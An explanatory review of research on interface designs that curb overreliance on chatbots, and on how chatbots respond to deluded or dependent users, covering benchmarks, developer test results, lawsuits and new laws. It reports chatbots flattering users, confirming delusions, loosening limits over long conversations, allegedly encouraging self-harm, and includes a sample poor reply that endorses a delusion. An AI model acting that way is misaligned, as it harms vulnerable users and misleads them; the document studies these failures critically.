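An interface can make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, make them wait for it, or show it only on request. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts a hasty decision. The best-known test with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), the designs in that test reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

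Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Showing the AI's answer only on request may not deter people much either. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who had to click to see the answer did so on about five out of six questions.

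Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested something close to having people answer before they consult a chatbot. They had 393 people read conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The scores mainly reflect the number of valid arguments in each essay.

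| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had to start alone did worse than those who had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes they did better, but no two groups' essay scores differed significantly, although early access impaired performance when people had enough time, according to the paper's abstract. The evidence is stronger that the effect of early access depends on the time available. Twenty extra minutes added 3.9 points for people who got the chatbot last and 0.7 for those who got it first.

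Participants who got the chatbot last scored no higher than people who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less of the documents than people without it. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between groups, so they probably couldn't tell which arrangement had helped them. The experiment shows how early help affects people's own thinking, but it provides little evidence about whether they would catch a wrong answer, because Zhi and colleagues found no errors in the chatbot's use of the documents during testing.

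An interface can also make people stop and think after the AI has produced something. Ghosh, Sarkar and their co-authors had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a series of writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group first had to identify assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt. People accepted faulty drafts least often after looking for assumptions and most often after the "what if" exercise. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt.

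The paper's abstract nevertheless recommends the assumptions prompt, although in one of the paper's statistical models that prompt produced the least accurate reviews. In that model, people also did better on the drafts with errors, while the raw figures show they did worse, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until they resolve this, the experiment is weak evidence that either prompt is better than none.

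Answering first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone and then saw the AI's answer. They had read that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, yet their accuracy reached only 49.8 per cent. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation by about 42 per cent. No group saw the AI's answer first, so it isn't clear how much of this reluctance to switch came from answering first.

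Answering first therefore seems most useful to someone with enough time and some relevant knowledge. The woman has both, and if she first writes that her friend can never keep anything to herself, she can compare that explanation with the chatbot's theory about envy. If she were asking about drug interactions, answering first might only commit her to a bad guess.

### Saying how sure it is

A chatbot's statement of uncertainty helps if the chatbot is less confident when it is wrong and the user can do better in those cases. Both conditions often fail. Language models tend to stay confident when they are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which people sensibly accepted more of an AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

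The way a chatbot expresses uncertainty can still make a difference. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI. Phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Impersonal phrases, such as a remark that there was some uncertainty, worked less well. But in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yazan and colleagues note that people who had the AI were still less accurate overall than people who did not. They also cite a test in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. So hedging can make people more cautious, but it does not reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

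More detailed signals have not solved the problem. In an experiment with 192 people, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed prepared answers to eight medical questions, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. The shading came from the probability the model had given each word:

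uncertainty of a word = 1 − probability of that word

A word with a probability of 0.7 therefore had an uncertainty of 30 per cent. This is a rough guide to error, since a word may have a low probability only because a synonym would fit just as well.

Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because they took the unshaded words as confirmed. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed. Scores for each step also led people to check less on the web, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues used a different method and layout for each display, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), it was still unclear how different styles of confidence indicator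 affect people's view of a chatbot.

Expressing uncertainty suits the woman's case better than most. The chatbot has good reason to be unsure because it has heard only her side, and she can find out more by asking her friend.

### Reasons and links

A chatbot can support its answer with reasons the user can assess or links she can open. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 308 people. Each person answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, and saw an AI's answer to each question. The AI was right half the time. The table shows the share of AI answers that people accepted. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from participants' accuracy.

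| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Some gaps are negative because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Explanations made people accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers by more. They therefore improved appropriate reliance modestly compared with a bare answer. Links improved it more, and were the only addition that lowered acceptance of wrong answers by a clear margin.

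The best design depends on how often the chatbot is right. If people kept accepting answers at these rates and the chatbot was right 90 per cent of the time, they would score 69 per cent with links alone, 72 per cent with explanations alone and 74 per cent with both. They would score higher with links alone than with both only if the chatbot was right less than about 57 per cent of the time.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong and links were available, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because careful people clicked more. Some participants treated the absence of links as a warning sign, which would stop working if a chatbot attached links to everything. The links in this experiment were also genuine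 and mostly relevant. Yazan and colleagues found that, on questions where websites disagree, people who checked websites did no better than people who didn't.

An explanation is most useful when it is easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one, but checking a fluent paragraph about a rare disease is usually no easier than researching the answer yourself. Readers can still spot contradictions without knowing the subject. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by figures that put the share nearer half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves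 and 83.3 per cent when they were consistent. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. This could help, but it would miss explanations that are wrong without contradicting themselves. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones.

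Neither links nor reasons would help the woman much. No website records why her friend talked, and a link to an article about envy between friends would only make the theory look better supported than it is.

### Questions instead of answers

A chatbot can also ask questions that help users reason for themselves. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, gave 210 people statements to judge, some of them logically flawed. An AI that turned its explanation into a question helped people recognise the flawed statements better than one that explained its verdict, and better than no feedback. The method still depends on the AI correctly identifying the flaw to ask about.

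More recent studies found drawbacks to such questions. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people took about twice as long to revise a maths problem when the AI asked questions as when it told them what to improve, and they rated the questioning AI as less practical. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared a questioning chatbot with one that gave long answers to instructors who wanted to improve their teaching. The instructors sent about ten messages each to the questioning chatbot and four to the other. More of them said the questioning chatbot taught them something, but many preferred the one that gave answers. Neither study tested whether questions help people reject wrong suggestions while keeping right ones, so the 2023 experiment is still the better evidence on this.

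Many chatbots now ask questions for a different purpose, to find out what the user wants before they answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that these clarifying questions can make people less careful. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about preferences, such as whether they would fit the lock themselves. Each person received three replies, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a lock that could not be installed in time.

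People who had answered questions accepted 76 per cent of the good replies unchanged and 52 per cent of the faulty ones, compared with 61 and 39 per cent for the others. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and faulty replies was almost the same in both groups, at 24 and 22 points, so the questions made people more accepting without making them better at telling good replies from faulty ones. People who had answered questions also spent less time reading each reply, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81, and said they felt less need to double-check.

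The questions seem to have made people feel, wrongly, that part of the task was settled. When the error was in a part the chatbot had asked about, people accepted 60 per cent of replies, compared with 43 per cent when the error was elsewhere. In the lock example, someone who has said she will fit the lock herself sees that the plan includes this, and may not notice that the lock arrives too late. The questions also made the replies more personal, so Zheng and colleagues can't say whether people were less careful because of the questions or because the replies suited them better.

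If the chatbot asks the woman with the message whether she wants a gentle or a firm draft, she may feel understood and send a draft that still mentions envy. If it instead asks when her friend has ever seemed envious, she has to look for evidence and may find none.

### Warnings

The main chatbots permanently display a notice that they can make mistakes. The same notice appears under right and wrong answers, so users can't tell from it which to reject. It can help them accept right answers more often than wrong ones only if it prompts them to check and the checking works. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and others in which disclaimers about a language model's limitations reduced excessive trust. They also point out that people often accept wrong answers despite the notices on the main platforms.

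More specific warnings have had mixed results. They helped in Vicente and Matute's medical task but not in the experiment with the opinionated writing assistant. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the permanent notice by itself, in ordinary use, on both right and wrong answers. Knowing about flattery protected users in Chandra and colleagues' formal model, but a line of small print doesn't make anyone track a chatbot's replies as closely as those users did.

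### Tone and memory

A neutral tone doesn't slow users down, but it may not improve their judgement much. Warmth probably makes people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, so removing it would lower acceptance of both. The case for a neutral tone is stronger where warmth makes bad advice harder to notice. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was worse.

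Most of the evidence on limiting a chatbot's memory is about how chatbots behave, with very little about how people respond. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a model was more sycophantic when it had a user profile, which is a reason to let people switch memory off for some questions. But in the closest test with people, the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, a chatbot that kept notes did not make people noticeably worse at spotting impossible suggestions. Nobody seems to have tested whether users judge advice better after turning memory off or starting a fresh conversation. Either step could also make the advice worse, for example if the chatbot no longer has a record of a user's allergy.

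### How the user words the request

Users can change how they phrase their messages without waiting for a company to redesign its chatbot. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether chatbots flatter users less when users ask a question than when they assert something. The researchers wrote 40 questions with no clear answer, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each into ten assertions, which varied in how certain they sounded, whether they used "I" or "the user", and whether they affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 versions, and two language models scored each reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

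Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the 15-point scale. Sycophancy increased with the user's certainty, from plain statements to "I believe" to "I am convinced", and was somewhat higher when the wording used "I" rather than "the user".

The researchers then had software rewrite assertions as questions. The odds of a higher sycophancy score, calculated from their statistical model, fell by a little under half when they told the chatbot not to be sycophantic. The odds fell by about 60 per cent when they told it to rephrase the message as a question before answering, and by about 80 per cent when a separate model did the rephrasing. The last method probably worked best because the answering model never received the original assertion.

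Part of the difference between questions and assertions comes from the measure, because a chatbot can hardly agree too much with a person who asks a neutral question and gives no opinion. The advice can still be useful, since withholding an opinion is a good way to avoid flattery. But the experiment had no human participants and no right answers, so it can't show whether asking questions improves people's judgement. It also tested only single messages, and the UK AI Security Institute says the effect may not carry over to longer conversations, where the user has often revealed what she thinks. Allan Brooks kept asking ChatGPT questions about his discovery, but by then he had already given it many opinions to agree with.

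The woman only has to change her message slightly. Instead of writing "I'm convinced she did it out of envy", she can ask what might lead someone to repeat a friend's secret. She gets less sympathy this way, and she has to keep her theory to herself until she has heard other explanations.

### What friction costs

Friction, such as having to justify each acceptance, lowers overreliance by making people pause, including at right answers. They will also reject some good advice and spend time checking answers that didn't need it. Friction is a poor choice for a chatbot that is nearly always right about train times, and a better one for decisions that are hard to reverse or questions the user knows more about than the chatbot.

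People often don't recognise or choose the designs that help them. Reviewers in the writing experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, though the combination did not measurably reduce overreliance. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people chose to continue with a sycophantic chatbot. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A company that adds friction therefore risks losing users to a competitor that doesn't.

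Some researchers are trying to use friction more selectively. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant argues for its answer when the user seems to trust it too little, and for a different answer when the user seems to trust it too much. Others want to avoid interrupting people at all. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on a writing assistant when it was presented as having values of its own. Lower reliance isn't necessarily an improvement, though, because people may also turn down good suggestions.

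It is also unclear whether any of these benefits last. The 2025 and 2026 experiments on delayed access, plan reviews, uncertainty displays, links and clarifying questions each tested people in a single session. Of the studies discussed here, only the one by Akbulut and colleagues ran for several days, and it tested personalisation, not a safeguard. Prompts that work once may stop working when people see them every day. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on forcing functions that found "alert fatigue" among doctors, and other work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

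## How should a chatbot respond to a dependent or deluded user, and who makes it do so?

A chatbot that agrees with a deluded user strengthens the delusion, but one that bluntly contradicts him may drive him away. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin warns that people often withdraw when somebody attacks their beliefs directly, and may end up more isolated. A chatbot's user can also avoid an answer he dislikes more easily than a patient can, by asking for another or opening a rival chatbot that agrees with him.

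Psychiatrists had to decide how to respond to delusions long before chatbots existed. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) describes "non-collusive empathy", the approach recommended in clinical guidance. The clinician accepts that the experience is real to the patient, avoids agreeing with the delusion, and turns the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. The paper cites a study of acute care in which psychiatrists asked patients what they believed and how it affected them, but questioned the beliefs only cautiously, because patients might become defensive and stop cooperating.

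Moore and colleagues, who studied the chat logs of 19 people, recommend that general-purpose chatbots never misrepresent themselves as sentient or express romantic or platonic interest in a user.

### A poor reply and a better one

Suppose a man writes that the radio at work keeps playing songs about whatever he was just thinking, and that someone at the station may be trying to tell him something. A poor reply might be:

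> You're noticing something most people would miss. That many matches is hard to put down to chance. Shall we keep a log and work out what the message is?

This praises him, treats the message as real and gives him a task that will produce more "evidence", since anyone who listens for matching songs will hear some. A better reply might be:

> That sounds unsettling, especially at work, where you can't switch it off. I don't see a reason to think the station is sending you messages. It plays the same songs to everyone, and the ones that fit your thoughts stand out. Can you think of another explanation? How have you been sleeping? It's worth telling your doctor if this keeps happening, and perhaps someone at home tonight.

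In the better reply, the chatbot begins with the user's feeling, which he can't be wrong about. It then declines to endorse his claim, gives a reason he can check, and asks him for another explanation. It also asks about sleep because sleep is linked to mania. A cautious clinician might leave out the disagreement and only ask questions. OpenAI's own published example is blunter. The user believes that passing planes are stealing his thoughts, and the chatbot tells him that no aircraft can do that.

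How firmly a chatbot should disagree depends on the user. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people changed their minds even when they knew the chatbot was going to argue with them, and Allan Brooks gave up his supposed mathematical discovery once Gemini told him it was almost certainly false. But those people could still respond to evidence, and someone with a true delusion may not. A chatbot can't examine its users to find out which kind it is talking to. The better reply above is a compromise that would work reasonably well for either.

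A dependent user may have no false belief to correct. If a user writes that she would rather talk to the chatbot than to her friends, it can thank her and keep helping, but it shouldn't say that it misses her when she is away. It can also ask about her friends, because the right advice depends on whether, for example, they have moved away or she finds seeing them more of an effort than she used to.

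### Testing replies over a long conversation

Researchers mostly test replies with simulated users. In Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech released in 2025, the language model Kimi K2 plays an open-minded, trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model grades every reply for behaviours such as pushing back, reinforcing a delusion or suggesting outside help. The Decoder reported initial scores of more than 86 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced a test with 16 scripted cases of 12 turns, which escalate in four phases. The test scores whether the chatbot confirms the delusion, whether it enables harm and whether it steers the user towards help.

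Aquilina and colleagues added a comparison that these tests lacked, between users with a delusion and users with distress alone. They had a model play two such versions of each of 30 invented people, based on 40 real case reports, in 16-turn conversations that became steadily more distressed. In the versions with a delusion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it to some degree in fewer than 5 per cent of replies, the largest freely downloadable model in 41 per cent, and three smaller ones in 53 to 61 per cent.

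The weaker models recognised distress about equally often in both versions, but they did less about it when it was part of a delusion, in the worst case suggesting help 4.5 times less often. These failures were more common when the chatbot had accepted more of the user's premises, but not when it had validated the user's feelings more. This supports the clinicians' distinction between sympathy and agreement.

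Having the models look for a delusion before working out how to respond made them confirm delusions less often, but having them assess the user's distress first did not. However, the models most in need of this help were also unreliable at spotting delusions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on how the company tested the models, shows that testing single messages misses much of the problem. The table gives the share of acceptable responses in Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm. The "bare model" columns give results without the standing instructions that the model receives on Claude.ai.

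| Model | Single risky messages, bare model | Whole conversations, bare model | Whole conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a conversation passes only if the model behaves well throughout. A model that failed on 0.7 per cent of messages, independently each time, would fail at least once in about 13 per cent of conversations with 20 replies. The rest may come from tougher test cases or from the model becoming more permissive as the conversation goes on. Anthropic's reviewers saw some of this permissiveness in other harmful conversations, where the model sometimes loosened limits it had already set. The margins of error are too wide to rank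 the four models. The results concern self-harm, so they are only indirect evidence about delusions.

The DelusionEval test by Moore and colleagues gives more direct evidence by having newer models continue real conversations that went wrong. GPT-5.4's replies were delusional 15.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 64.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had one of the lowest rates of delusional replies but discouraged harm in only 5 per cent of the replies where it should have, so a model can avoid reinforcing a delusion and still fail to protect the user. When the conversation included 350 more earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a suicidal statement rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

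Real transcripts avoid the artificiality of simulated users, but the user's messages don't change in response to the model being tested. If the model gently disagrees, the user's next message is still a reply to the original chatbot's flattery. A test using transcripts therefore shows whether a model will join in an already well-developed delusion, but not whether it would have let the conversation get that far. *SimAI* (2026) describes a test that combines simulated users with prepared openings. Across 42 simulated users, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average risk score, GPT-4o had the highest, and Gemini 3 Pro was in between.

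Another weakness of all these tests is that researchers usually reach the model through a programming interface instead of the app people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations, half through the interface and half in the ChatGPT app, where research assistants pasted in a simulated user's messages by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the interface as in the app, and suggested outside help 40 times less often. But GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app.

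A chatbot's behaviour can also change from month to month while the model's name stays the same. When Paech tested GPT-5's chat version in August 2025, bad behaviours outnumbered good ones by about ten to one. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues found roughly the reverse. OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime, which probably explains the difference. A published score may therefore describe a version that is no longer available.

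### What developers have changed

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50 to 97 per cent. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult mental health conversations found 39 per cent fewer unsatisfactory ones from the new model than from GPT-4o.

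OpenAI wrote the standard, built the test and trained the model, so its scores need outside confirmation, and Kirgis and colleagues provide some. In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5. The two suggested seeking help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation got worse, which is when it matters. However, GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and seldom pushed back. One simulated user told it that he was in an ambulance, and then that he had arrived at hospital, while continuing to type. GPT-5 congratulated him on getting help and did not question his account.

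OpenAI also redirects some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer before answering. Kirgis and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot test this on a large scale. ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the system detects signs of self-harm.

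Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. Claude may give emotional support, but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Under the constitution's test for manipulation, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

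Test results suggest progress towards these aims, with some gaps. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages with a clear risk. When the company had models take over real conversations partway through, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. In conversations about disordered eating, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessor to promise that it would always be available or to present itself as a confidant. But it sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help, and described self-harm as a way of getting relief, even while discouraging it. Anthropic changed Claude.ai's standing instructions to address this, but says the change only partly worked. Other companies that build products on the model have to write their own instructions.

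Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, made the most drastic change. In November 2025 it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after limiting them to two hours a day. This removes the risk for minors whose age the company can identify, but not for adults, who made up most of the known cases of delusion.

### Lawsuits

Developers made most of these changes under public and legal pressure. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and seven more lawsuits followed in November, including Allan Brooks's.

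The lawsuits continued through 2026. In July a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek real-world help, Dunya News reported in *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). The same month, Harrison Dupré's *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (2026) described a lawsuit over an Alabama woman who took her own life after ChatGPT allegedly stoked her religious delusions.

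Some later lawsuits make different kinds of claim. One alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a campaigning legal organisation, announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In November, a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

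These are allegations, and a complaint quotes the messages that make the chatbot look worst. To win, the plaintiffs will generally have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm, which is as hard in court as in medicine. But lawsuits can force companies to hand over complete chat logs and internal test results, which researchers rarely see.

In an earlier case, a mother sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle this case and several others. A settlement can compensate a family and make companies more careful, but it does not establish whether the chatbot caused the death.

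### The attorneys general and new laws

In December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 American states and territories wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Character.AI and other companies, demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to undergo independent audits, set up a way to report and respond to incidents, and notify users exposed to harmful outputs. The letter created no new legal duties, but the attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws, and several states have since subpoenaed OpenAI.

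California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on operators of "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to crisis services. They must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires reminders for adults too.

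These laws are better suited to preventing suicide than delusion. The procedure SB 243 requires would not stop a chatbot from telling a man that the radio was sending him messages, as long as he didn't mention harming himself. Reminders also seem unlikely to help much. Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours, so he could have seen up to 100 reminders at one every three hours. But he already knew it was a machine, and his mistake was to believe what it told him about mathematics.

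A law against endorsing delusions would be harder to write, because someone would have to decide which beliefs count as delusions. Legislators could more easily require companies to run tests like DelusionEval and publish the results. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that the researchers want new standards for flagging sensitive conversations, more openness about safety training and clear rules on when to escalate a crisis. Any required test should cover the product people use, because results differ so much between the app and the programming interface.

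### False alarms and privacy

A system that looks for deluded users is likely to flag mostly people who are well. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If a detector caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, then among a million users it would flag 630 people with signs of illness and 9,993 without, so about 16 in 17 alarms would be false.

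The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only makes the chatbot reply more carefully, the harm is small. The man with the radio might have been joking, in which case the more careful reply would waste a few seconds of his time and perhaps irritate him. If an alarm sends his conversation to a stranger, or the police to his door, the same error rate is much harder to defend.

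Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis workers could review flagged conversations and step into the chat. Many of their participants had been in crisis repeatedly while messaging a chatbot, so they doubt that giving people a phone number is enough. Their suggestion is reasonable when a user has said he intends to kill himself. If it were applied to every possible delusion, strangers would read the private conversations of 16 well people for each one who might be ill. The people who most need help might also learn to say less.

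The same group wants companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with researchers and health authorities. That would help answer many open questions about causes and warning signs, but long personal conversations are hard to anonymise. For DelusionEval, eight researchers checked the excerpts by hand after software had removed names and other identifiers, and the team decided it could not reliably check longer histories this way. Secure access for approved researchers would be safer than publishing the data.

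### Adults' choices, and people with no one else

Adults are entitled to unusual beliefs, and a chatbot that treated every prophecy or ghost story as a symptom would be insulting and useless. But declining to endorse a belief doesn't stop anyone from holding it. A chatbot can explain what a religion teaches about prophecy without telling a user that he is a prophet. Published refusal rates are also low. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 0.45 per cent of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm on Claude.ai, and none as a bare model. These figures don't count unwanted expressions of concern, which may annoy people more often than refusals do.

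Fiction is a harder case because a novelist should be able to use a chatbot to write about a machine that falls in love, but the same permission can let the chatbot play along with someone who has stopped treating the story as fiction. Moore and colleagues found this in a large Qwen model. The model's written reasoning was that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the narrative it was "alive" through the user's love. A sensible policy would let the chatbot write the love story but have it step out of the story as soon as the user seemed to believe it.

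The objection about lost support is strongest for people who have nobody else. Advice to call a friend doesn't help them, and a sudden cut-off can hurt, as the reaction to GPT-4o's withdrawal showed. A ban on expressing "platonic interest" might also remove some of the warmth that lonely people value, and the evidence that such warmth causes delusions is weak. There is a stronger case against letting chatbots claim to be sentient or in love, because a lonely user may make real decisions based on those claims.

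A chatbot can be warm and still protect these users. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, the danger came from accepting the user's premises, and sympathy alone didn't predict it. If the man with the radio has no one at home to tell, the chatbot can keep talking to him that evening without agreeing with his belief about the station, and help him write down what he wants to say to a doctor in the morning.
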